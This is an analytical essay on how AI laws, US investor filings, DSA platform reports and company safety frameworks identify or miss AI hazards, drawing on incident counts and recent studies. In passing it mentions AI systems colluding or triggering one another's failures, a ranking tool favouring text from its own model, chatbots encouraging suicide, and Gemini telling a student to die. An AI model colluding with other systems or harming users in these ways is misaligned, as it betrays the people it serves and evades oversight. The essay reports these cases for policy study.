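Talking to applicants could fill some of these gaps, but Article 27 does not require it. The European Parliament's 2023 version would have given equality bodies, consumer agencies and data protection authorities six weeks to comment. The final article omits this consultation, though Ferrigno and colleagues still describe it as part of the duty. Recital 96 only says that deployers could involve affected groups where appropriate.

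ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, considers stakeholder engagement essential to these assessments. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, a report for a Spanish civil society coalition, Russo Botero and Scott (2025) also call for active participation.

Even a willing council would struggle to consult job applicants. Trade unions mostly represent people who already have jobs, and rejected applicants have no organisation and rarely know one another. If 2% of applicants use screen readers and the council invites 12 applicants at random, there is a 78% chance that none of them uses one. The council would do better to approach disability groups directly and seek out people whom the tool ranked low. Those who reply will still tend to have time and confidence, which long-term unemployment can take away.

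ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* says that an assessment must inform the decision to deploy a system, not merely justify it afterwards. If a council consults applicants after signing a three-year contract, acting on what they say will be expensive.

The council could cheaply add a short survey to every rejection email, asking what the process was like and whether other employers had recently turned the applicant down without an interview. The answers would come from a self-selected group and could not prove that a shared tool was responsible. But if many people described the same run of instant rejections, the council could raise a hazard with the provider that neither of them could have found in its own files.

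## Harms that the laws leave out or reach late

A survey of rejected applicants might reveal a hazard that appears in no company file or statute. Where an assessor should start depends heavily on how common such hazards are. She can start with AI law and miss little if it covers almost everything that could go wrong, but if it omits whole kinds of harm, she needs sources other than the law to identify them.

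### Counting what US federal documents mention

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) checked 684 US federal documents against a list of 24 AI risks. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by Georgetown University's CSET research centre. They include laws, executive orders, agency documents and bills that never passed. Each document's last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

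A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored every document on every risk. It gave a 1 if the risk was absent and a 2 for a brief mention without specific measures. A 3 meant that the document described clear measures against the risk, usually in at least a paragraph. These are some of the results:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 |
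| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Risks from interacting AI agents | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

Almost half of the documents mention security, but only about one in eighteen mentions environmental harm. Risks from interacting agents include AI systems colluding or triggering one another's failures. AI welfare, which concerns the interests of AI systems that might be able to suffer, is unsurprisingly absent, because legal definitions of harm usually cover people, property and the environment. Legislators would have to widen those definitions before the law could cover it.

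These figures measure how much attention each risk gets, but an assessor needs only one document that mentions a hazard to put it on her list. Together, the 684 documents mention 23 of the 24 risks, but nobody reads them all. If she read ten at random, she would almost certainly find security mentioned. She would have about a 44% chance of finding environmental harm and about a 12% chance of finding interacting agents.

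Discrimination appears in far fewer documents than security but is more often covered in detail. Of the documents that mention discrimination, 43% also describe measures against it, compared with 22% for security. For the job-ranking tool, the 37 detailed documents on discrimination are probably more useful than hundreds of passing references to cyberattacks.

### The gap in finance

Hung and colleagues also wanted to know whether the documents concentrate on the sectors in most danger. They used a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The experts answered anonymously over three rounds. For each pair of a sector and a risk, the researchers calculated

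gap = (rating − 1) / 4 − share

where the share is the proportion of the documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector.

Finance and insurance has the largest gap between how vulnerable experts consider a sector and how often the documents mention it. Its median rating was 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad group of risks mention the sector. For fraud and scams, the figure is 20%. A rating of 5 counts as 1, so the gap is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Public administration has one of the smallest gaps, because more than half of the documents mention it and experts consider it less vulnerable.

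The formula exaggerates the problem, because the gap for fraud would be zero only if every document about fraud mentioned banks. Hung and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank sectors. Their appendix also swaps the definition of fraud with that of cyberattacks and weapons. This may be a printing error, but if the model used the swapped definitions, the 20% figure measures something else.

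The ranking also doesn't show that bank customers lack protection, because AGORA mostly excludes laws that apply to everyone and don't mention AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act dates from 1974, so a count of AI documents would normally leave it out, but an assessor can infer several hazards of credit scoring from it. Someone working at a bank would therefore need to look beyond laws with "AI" in the title.

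### How far to trust the counts

The researchers chose the model after a small trial, which according to CSET compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. A larger validation study was still under way when the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the mapping project, described its work.

One of the 24 labels, "governance failure", has already proved unreliable. It means that rules or oversight cannot keep up with AI, and the instructions limited it to documents that describe such a failure. But nearly every document about governance describes rules and oversight, so the label is easy to misapply. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model does not apply the category accurately enough for anyone to conclude that it is widely covered. Hung and colleagues still report 267 documents that mention it and count governance among the risks that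 get more attention, but neither finding is reliable enough to use.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the model tends to report coverage that isn't there when a text contains governance language. This makes the low counts more believable, since the true number of documents on interacting agents may be below nine.

The initiative's wider map covers more than 1,000 documents as of 23 March 2026. Security, robustness, privacy and transparency are among the risks mentioned in the most documents, while AI welfare, interacting agents, the devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm are mentioned in the fewest. Most of the documents are American and federal, so the two studies share much of their material. The same model also labelled both, which further limits how far one can confirm the other. Neither provides much evidence about law elsewhere.

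Neither count distinguishes a mention from an enforceable duty. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored pairs of policies and risks and found enforceable provisions in only 2% of them, nearly all in the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. AIR 2024 traced only 7 of its 45 risk categories to binding requirements even in the AI Act.

### What the European Commission found in 3,791 incidents

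A better test of the AI Act is to compare it with things that have gone wrong. The European Commission has to review the Act's lists every year. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), made this comparison by sorting all 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitor recorded from January 2024 to May 2025.

Almost half of the incidents were outside the Act's scope or, in the Commission's view, sufficiently covered by other EU law. About 10% concerned products such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles. Some were unlabelled deepfakes, which the Act's transparency rules address, and others described dangers that had not yet hurt anyone. The remaining 30%, or roughly 1,100 incidents, needed a closer look to see whether a ban or a high-risk category applied. The Commission found "a considerable number" in both groups that the existing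 lists did not clearly cover.

The review gives few exact figures because the monitor's summaries were often too short to classify an incident properly. The monitor also collects its incidents mainly from news reports around the world. The review is therefore weak evidence of how much the Act misses, but it helps explain why particular harms are missing. That reason affects where else an assessor should look.

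### Systems outside the scope

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because these are largely matters for the member states. For example, an army's image recognition software might mark an ambulance as a military vehicle. The laws of war still protect the ambulance, but the AI Act does not require the provider to look for such errors. The exclusion is based on who has the power to legislate, so an assessor cannot infer from it how dangerous the software is. She could still use Article 15's robustness requirements as prompts for identifying hazards.

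The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A university could build a model that infers depression from recordings of students' voices and use it only in a study. If a researcher then told a healthy student that she was probably depressed, she could be distressed. The Act would not cover this harm, though data protection law would apply and an ethics committee's rules might. The exemption would end if a company later put the model on the market, but by then the recordings might already have leaked.

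Other systems are missing because Annex III lists specific uses. Respondents to the European Commission's consultation pointed out that the list does not clearly cover software that screens tenants. It also covers life and health insurance but not motor insurance. Tenant screening closely resembles ranking job applicants. In both, the software compares people with past cases, a busy employee sees a list, and those at the bottom may never learn why they ranked low. An assessor could take most of the ranking tool's hazards and ask what each would mean for someone looking for a flat, whether or not Annex III ever covers tenant screening.

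### Harms below a threshold

Some laws apply only to very large harms. California's SB 53 is largely about "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve conduct the law lists, such as expert-level help from the model with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

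New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reporting duties in both laws apply to only a handful of developers. The duties cover only security breaches, loss of control and catastrophic harms.

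Suppose 60 people in different towns kill themselves over two years after a chatbot encourages them to. The total is above the threshold of 50 in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but these are 60 separate incidents, and none is clearly among the kinds of incident the definition lists. An assessor who took her hazards from that definition would list weapons and cyberattacks but probably not suicide.

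The AI Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people also set a threshold of significant harm. The European Commission is unsure how this will work for scams. A fraudster might take €150 from each of 2,000 pensioners by cloning their grandsons' voices. The total is €300,000, but it is debatable whether any one pensioner has suffered significant financial harm. The Commission intends to watch how member states interpret the requirement.

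Someone making a first list of hazards does not need to adopt any of these limits, or the EU's threshold for reporting serious incidents.

### Harms with no single victim

Many of the incidents in the European Commission's review involved political disinformation, mostly deepfake videos and images. These incidents fit under Annex III's heading on justice and democratic processes, but none of the uses listed there clearly covers them.

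Suppose 200,000 voters see a fabricated video of a candidate, who then loses by 900 votes. The candidate may be able to sue for the damage to her reputation. But nobody can show that the video changed the result, and no voter can claim the damage to the election as a personal loss. An assessment organised around individual rights could easily record the harm to the candidate and miss the harm to the election.

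Environmental harm is similar. Ranking 400 CVs takes a trivial amount of electricity, and the provider could honestly say so. The harm comes from the combined demand of millions of such uses, which no provider sees. Hung and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid such subjects because the parties find it hard to agree on how to distribute the costs and benefits. If so, the laws may continue to leave out environmental harm even after it is well understood.

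### Slow harms and hazards without a name

A recruiter who has used the ranking tool for five years may become worse at judging CVs without it. Article 14 relies on people who can understand the system's output and override it when necessary, but it doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether using the system gradually weakens that ability. The decline would happen without any single incident, and the recruiter may feel as competent as ever. To check for it, an employer could have recruiters assess 50 applications without the ranking each year and compare their judgements over time.

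Legislators also cannot name hazards that nobody has thought of. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the text had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which they could do only because the law was still being negotiated.

Some hazards are still unknown, and researchers have only begun to describe others. For example, an employer's ranking tool and the assistant that helps an applicant write her CV might use the same language model. The tool might then favour that model's style and mark down people who wrote their CVs themselves, even though neither product is faulty when tested alone. Only nine federal documents mention interacting agents, so an assessor is unlikely to learn of this hazard from a statute.

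### Nudification apps

Some harms are missing only for a time. The EU's ban on nudification apps shows how long that time can be.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | An app called DeepNude, which "undresses" women in photographs, attracts press coverage; its creator withdraws it within days |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, with no ban on such apps |
| September 2023 | The case in Almendralejo becomes public |
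| June 2024 | The EU adopts the Act, still without a ban |
| June and July 2025 | Respondents to the Commission's consultation raise AI-generated nude images |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes amendments to the Act, again without a ban |
| Early 2026 | Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produces non-consensual nudes, causing an international scandal |
| March 2026 | The Council and the Parliament each add a ban |
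| 7 May 2026 | The two institutions reach agreement |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies |

Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the outrage over Grok. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces it to the Council's and Parliament's negotiating positions in March. Legislators acted quickly after the scandal, and the ban applied within a year, but that was seven and a half years after DeepNude. Anyone assessing an image generator in 2020 could have read about the hazard in a newspaper, but no draft of the Act existed yet.

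The European Commission concluded that the Act's existing bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover nudification apps, because these apps do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. Legislators had pictured the victim as someone the system influences, and an assessor working from those two bans would probably have done the same.

The annual review is supposed to detect such gaps. It identified this one, but the Commission published the review on 20 May 2026, thirteen days after the other institutions had agreed on the ban.

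The new provision helps identify more hazards than a bare prohibition would. The European Union's amending regulation bans selling a system if its purpose is to make intimate images. It also bans selling a system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The provider of an ordinary image generator therefore has to consider how users might get around its filters. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

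The AI Act's ban on use applies to deployers, and the Act does not count people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity as deployers. Pupils who use an app on their classmates' photographs would therefore probably not breach the Act, though they may well commit a crime.

### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or fictional character, and some people talk to one for hours a day. In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died in February 2024 after months of messages with a character on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company that October. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. Both lawsuits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to the deaths.

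New York's law on AI companions, the first of its kind in the US, took effect on 5 November 2025, about 21 months after the boy's death in Florida. Operators must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours of continued use. California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. It requires a similar procedure for suicide and self-harm, and at least every three hours operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's suicide prevention office.

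These laws deal better with crisis than with dependence. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening, and over two years stops seeing her friends, may never mention suicide or use the chatbot for three hours at a stretch. An assessor who worked backward from the two statutes to hazards would identify a chatbot that ignores a user in crisis, but might miss one that is always available, never disagrees and slowly replaces other people.

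The frequency of this harm is also hard to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many conversations each year involve an AI system encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They searched one public incident database and found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 they found twelve, with an estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Six of the twelve were about individuals, three described safety tests, and three covered many people. One of those last three relied on figures that OpenAI had released about its users.

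Most of the rise from two to at least 10,000 comes from a few entries that cover many people, so it doesn't mean that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous. News-based records also undercount slow harms such as dependence. A legislature or assessor waiting for reliable figures could have waited a long time.

In the EU, most companion chatbots are still outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission found that most chatbots offering emotional support don't fit any of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Some count as medical devices, some are high-risk because they recognise emotions, and the most harmful might breach the bans on manipulation. For the rest, the Commission plans to monitor developments and collect evidence.

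### How the AI Act's lists can change

Whether the EU can act sooner next time depends partly on which list needs changing.

| Change | Who can make it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a banned practice to Article 5 | Parliament and Council, through new legislation | The Commission looks for a practice that violates EU values or rights and a gap in other EU law |
| Adding a use to one of Annex III's eight areas | The Commission, by delegated act | The risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed |
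| Removing a use from Annex III | The Commission, by delegated act | The use no longer poses a high risk, and overall protection does not fall |
| Adding a ninth area to Annex III | Parliament and Council, through new legislation | The Commission must review the need by 2 August 2028 |

A delegated act is a measure that the Commission adopts itself, and it takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. This is quicker than legislation, but it only works within the eight existing areas. The Commission could probably add tenant screening under essential services. Companion chatbots do not obviously belong to any of these areas, so making them high-risk might require a new law to add one.

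The Commission may not yet be able to use the quick route to add uses. According to *Article 7* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this power applies from 2 December 2027 because legislators postponed that part of the Act.

Legislation can be slow even when nobody objects strongly. One US measure that Hung and colleagues examined, on research fellowships at the National Weather Service, took 664 days to pass. The EU adopted its 2026 amendments in 231 days, partly because legislators wanted to postpone the high-risk rules, which were about to apply. A ban proposed by itself might not have had the same deadline.

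In its annual review, the European Commission is cautious about recommending additions. It found that software for independent learning did not need to be classified as high-risk, partly because no incidents were on record. About 20% of the 547 consultation responses suggested changes to Annex III, and slightly more than 10% suggested new bans. The Commission counted everyone who left those questions blank as satisfied with the lists. Most member states thought it was too early to change anything, because the high-risk rules had not begun to apply.

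An assessor doesn't need to wait for incidents or enforcement before listing a hazard, since she can delete it later if it proves unnecessary. The review can help her because it names practices that the Commission considered but left off the lists, including debt collection software, addictive design, scams and emotion recognition in migration. For someone assessing a debt collection chatbot, the review is probably more useful than Annex III.

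### Whether other duties fill the gaps

These omissions arguably matter less than they seem, because Article 9 also covers foreseeable risks that are not on any list. Criminal, data protection and consumer law apply too, even though they rarely mention AI.

Article 9 covers most of these harms for the ranking tool. If recruiters lose the ability to judge CVs, or the tool ranks text written by its own model higher, applicants could be unfairly rejected. This threatens their fundamental rights, so the provider must address the risks it can foresee and reasonably reduce. Environmental harm is harder to include because Article 9 does not mention the environment.

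The duty to look for unlisted hazards in Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. Most companion chatbots are not on the high-risk list in Annex III, so the duty does not cover them. It is therefore absent where that list has its largest gaps.

General law has reached some of these harms well before AI-specific law. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind the companion chatbot Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. New York's law took effect 33 months later. In 2024, a Spanish youth court sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation over the images in Almendralejo, more than two years before the EU's ban applied. A practice that the AI Act doesn't address may therefore still be illegal under other laws.

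But in Spain the court punished the children who had used the app, and only after the pictures had spread. The case did not make the app's developers build a safer product. The Commission accepts that other EU laws approach such problems from different angles and may not fully address them. Many of the incidents it set aside involved privacy or copyright, which EU law already covered at the time. Authorities or courts could respond to those incidents, but the law had not prevented them.

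General rules are also of little help in identifying specific hazards. A duty to take reasonable care covers almost anything that could go wrong with a chatbot, but it doesn't list the possible harms. Someone who read the EU's data protection regulation might think of age checks and consent but would have little reason to think of a lonely user who stops calling her friends.

Court cases and regulators' decisions are more helpful than the rules they apply, because they describe what happened to somebody. The complaint in the Florida case recounts months of messages between a boy and a fictional character, including conversations about suicide. An assessor could have used that account to identify several specific hazards for a new chatbot a year before the first state law took effect.

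## Whether a legal definition of risk narrows the search

A gap in the law's list of hazards does little damage if companies look for the missing hazards anyway. Outsiders can rarely observe this search, so most of the evidence about it comes from documents that the law requires companies to publish.

### What US companies tell investors

Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, must describe their "material" risks in public filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a security. Under this rule, only investors' losses count, though the rule doesn't list specific AI hazards. If a ranking tool might wrongly reject applicants, the company that sells it has to mention that risk only if it could matter to investors, for instance because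 the applicants might sue.

Defenders of this rule expect harms to other people to affect investors eventually, through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Critics want "double materiality", under which companies would also report harms to others that never cost the company anything. *Whose Risks Count* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested the defenders' expectation by comparing AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors.

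The study used 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Most of the incidents involved no company registered with the SEC. For 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents, a company had an annual filing in force before the incident and filed another annual or quarterly report afterwards.

The researchers sorted incidents and filings by the 24 risk types that Hung and colleagues used for US federal documents. A filing counted as disclosing a risk type if it contained even one general sentence about AI causing that kind of harm.

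| When the company disclosed the incident's risk type | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and afterwards | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor afterwards | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors, breakdowns and attacks on the system. For harms to society, such as political disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information and concentration of power, the figure was only 2%.

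For example, in November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. Alphabet, Google's owner, mentioned no such risk in its filings before or after. In the same month, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. That incident counts as covered because Alphabet had warned investors that its AI work might lead to "harmful content".

Even when companies disclosed a risk, they often described only the harm to themselves. For 365 of the 951 incidents whose risk type appeared in a filing, the relevant passages covered only lawsuits, fines, lost revenue or damage to the company's reputation.

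### How well the matching works

The language model Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident and filing passage, following written instructions and quoting the source for each label. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded samples. The models agreed closely on an incident's risk type (kappa of 0.88 to 0.90) and less closely on who had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). They come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes, so the comparison with a human coder is more informative. Opus's kappa with the human coder was 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 filing passages.

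Matching by risk type favors the companies. In 89 of 94 sampled covered incidents, the passage described the kind of harm that occurred, but almost half of these matches relied on a general statement. For example, Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as covering a chatbot that made things up. A stricter test would therefore find more than half of the incidents missing.

The researchers also tried broader categories, which make a match easier.

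| Level of matching | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Harms to society missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| 7 broad domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 26% | 20% | 33% |

The 98% figure depends on using fine categories. The broad domains group inaccurate chatbot answers with damage to public information, so a warning about the first also counts as a warning about the second. But companies missed harms to society more often than they missed system failures at every level of detail. The choice of categories also can't easily explain the 26% in the last row, because those incidents involved companies whose filings mentioned no harm from AI.

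The companies disclosed 62% of system failures in advance, but 1% of harms to society. Chance does not explain this gap either. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, the figures would have been 54% and 29%.

### Reporting is different from knowing

A company may leave a hazard out of a filing because nobody thought of it, or because its lawyers decided that investors would not care. In December 2018, a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's next annual filing mentioned no harm from AI. The company almost certainly knew about the accident by then, but even injuries that are terrible for workers may have little financial effect on a company of Amazon's size.

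The same reasoning applies to much of the data. In 1,049 cases, companies had not disclosed the risk type before the incident, and they added it afterwards in only 99 of them. Most of these incidents had been in the news, so companies probably did not leave the risk out of their later filings through ignorance, though ignorance could explain some of the earlier omissions.

A disclosure is equally poor evidence that anyone searched for hazards. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a risk type, and 94% of them came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Companies seem to have responded more to general concern about AI than to their own experience. Similarly, earlier research cited in the paper found that after the SEC issued cybersecurity guidance in 2011,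 companies disclosed cyber risks regardless of their exposure.

The legal test of materiality did not change after ChatGPT's release, but the share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The test therefore leaves companies a lot of freedom in which risks they look for. Harms to society are the exception, since companies still missed 96% of them from 2024 onwards.

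### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services, is a closer test of what a legal list does, because it names categories. Article 34 requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess "systemic" risks every year. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) summarises the categories as:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
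- harm to elections, public debate and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health and individual well-being

Platforms must also consider how factors such as their recommendation algorithms, content moderation and advertising systems affect these risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the list of risks as non-exhaustive, so platforms can add to it.

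Nineteen services published their first assessments in late 2024, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025). Bernard compared the reports on five of them in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (2024).

| Service | How the company divided the risks | What it added to Article 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram (Meta) | 8 categories, 19 problem areas and, for Facebook, 122 risks | One category, "deceptive and misleading" |
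| YouTube (Google) | 40 risks across Google's services | No new category, but much more detail |
| TikTok | Close to the wording of the article | Nothing |
| X | Close to the wording of the article | No new category |

Meta's search for risks was narrower than its list of 122 suggests. Most of its 19 problem areas correspond to the company's own content rules, so its report deals mainly with users who break them. Excessive use, lost sleep and unhappy comparisons with other people's lives are missing or barely appear. The Instagram report is almost word for word the same as Facebook's, although the two platforms have users of different ages.

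Google started from a wider set of sources, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and its own earlier human rights assessments. Almost half of its 40 risks concern how its services work, such as AI systems that fail or features with addiction-like effects. TikTok did not cover every risk in the article. Bernard could not find full coverage of the risk to users' physical and mental well-being in its report, and CERRE's *Evaluating Systemic Risk Management Under the DSA* notes that TikTok reduced public health to medical misinformation.

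X kept to the legal categories but found some less obvious hazards within them, such as the possibility that users it suspends will move to more obscure platforms, where they meet fewer opposing views. A legal category can therefore prompt an assessor to think of hazards that the law does not mention. But a good entry in a report does not guarantee a good assessment, and X's auditor judged that the company had not robustly considered the factors in Article 34.

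### Missing risks that the law names

The second set of reports, from November 2025, was not much better on elections and public debate, according to *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) by the European advocacy groups Liberties and EPD. The groups found that platforms still blamed "bad actors" and rarely examined their own design. LinkedIn, a partial exception, considered whether its design might worsen harm but mostly concluded that its professional focus kept the risk low. The groups examined only one area of risk and set their own criteria, so their findings do not rule out progress on other risks.

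Article 34 expressly covers risks from the design of a service and includes recommendation algorithms among the factors it lists. Companies that ignored these risks therefore left out part of the legal list, which is evidence against the view that companies stop where the list ends. A commercial reason is more likely, since a platform that blames its own ranking algorithm may have to change something that earns it money.

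The law's list of factors does not include payments to people who post popular videos, so these payments are a useful comparison. A platform that pays by the view may encourage people to post shocking falsehoods. What to Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* urged platforms to assess and disclose such risks, and Liberties and EPD found that platforms rarely examined financial incentives as a main cause of harm. Platforms seem to have given factors little attention whether or not the law listed them.

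Regulators have done little to make their expectations clear. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national authorities, explicitly declined to set standards in its first report on these risks. However, eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that on 26 January 2026 the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly identified and reduced the risks of adding the chatbot Grok to its platform. Such enforcement could widen the search for hazards more than a longer list of risks in the law would.

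### The same companies under two laws

Meta and Alphabet wrote both US filings and DSA reports, so the two kinds of document can be compared. In the filings, Alphabet had disclosed none of its harms to society in advance, and Meta had disclosed only 4%. Yet misinformation is a recurring theme in Google's DSA report, and Meta's has separate problem areas for misinformation and disinformation. Both companies evidently knew about dangers that they did not present to investors as risks from AI.

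The comparison is imperfect because Allmendinger and colleagues counted only passages that mentioned AI, whereas a DSA report covers the whole platform. They would not have counted a filing's warning about misinformation unless it mentioned AI. Even so, the difference in reported risks suggests that a company's choice of risks depends partly on what the law requires and who will read the disclosure.

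The reports can also change while the law stays the same. Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports* says that LinkedIn removed references to earlier commitments on health misinformation and civic integrity, while TikTok wrote more about hate speech, elections and fact-checking. It links these changes to political pressure in the US and TikTok's exposure to regulators. The underlying hazards probably did not move in opposite directions on the two platforms.

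### Two Chinese companies

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* describes a case in which companies closely followed a national list of risks. China's interim measures on generative AI cover 20 of the taxonomy's 45 third-level risk categories. The policies of DeepSeek and Baidu, two Chinese AI developers, each covered more than 90% of those 20. The exceptions were unsafe autonomous operation and advice in heavily regulated fields. Both companies' terms make users responsible for the risks of using the service.

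The match between the policies and the law doesn't show that the law caused it. The case study includes no earlier versions of the policies and no comparison with how well American companies' policies cover the same 20 categories. Many AI companies would prohibit fraud or discrimination regardless of Chinese law.

DeepSeek's policies covered more than 70% of all 45 categories, so they must include at least 12 that the Chinese measures do not. DeepSeek also served customers in the EU and the US, so the additions may reflect the law there. In any case, a company can copy a list of prohibited uses into its terms without looking for hazards in its model.

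### What signatories of the EU code have reported

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models should eventually provide better evidence, because signatories must assess four specified risks and also search for others. Outsiders cannot yet count the risks that signatories have added, because signatories report to the EU's AI Office and none appears to have published the full model report that the code requires. Enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, and older models have until August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

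The nearest public evidence is the safety frameworks in which AI companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks, some of them by signatories of the code. Nine companies tracked between two and four kinds of risk, usually drawn from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Every company scored between 0 and 10% on having a process for finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 mentioned that testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned possible tests for "emerging risks", but none described a search designed to find them.

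Most companies also failed to explain why they left risks out. Cohere, however, said it excluded nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because the research on whether they would lead to real harm was too immature. Other assessors can dispute that reasoning, but when a company gives no reasons, they cannot tell whether it ever considered the risk.

These scores cover only written commitments, and a company's staff may do more than its framework promises. The researchers gave no credit for work described elsewhere, such as the open-ended testing Anthropic wrote about in 2022. Companies also have a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

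The frameworks followed voluntary commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, before the EU code existed, so companies had settled on a short list of risks without being legally required to. The code's four risks look very similar, and its drafters may have adopted categories that the industry already used.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a minority of companies' frameworks cover unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation, neither of which is among the code's specified risks. Several companies also added harmful manipulation to their frameworks in 2025, the year the code was published. The code may have prompted this, but the dates alone do not show that it did.

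The signatories' later discussions have covered both named and unnamed risks. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that one meeting of their taskforce dealt with harmful manipulation and with forecasting model capabilities. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that another meeting, in July 2026, considered using data on how people use models. Such data could reveal hazards that nobody specified, provided that whoever examines it doesn't look only for the named risks.

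### A narrower search, a narrower report or no search

If legal definitions narrow the search for hazards, companies should know less about harms those definitions leave out. TikTok's report is consistent with this, since the company followed the wording of Article 34 closely and added almost nothing. But its staff may have discussed many other hazards and left them out of the report. The neglect of design risks is some evidence against this explanation, because the law named those risks.

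There is better evidence that the law shapes what companies report, which can be only some of the risks they have identified internally. Companies left out harms that had already been in the news, and Meta and Alphabet told European regulators about dangers they did not describe to investors as AI risks. Bernard also points out that platforms may attract lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity if they volunteer details about their risks.

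Narrow reporting could still limit what companies search for later, though. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that once a risk appears in a company's filings, the company's internal risk managers may start to monitor it. If so, a hazard that companies never have to report may never get a budget or staff. The effect would build up over several years and be hard to see in one round of documents.

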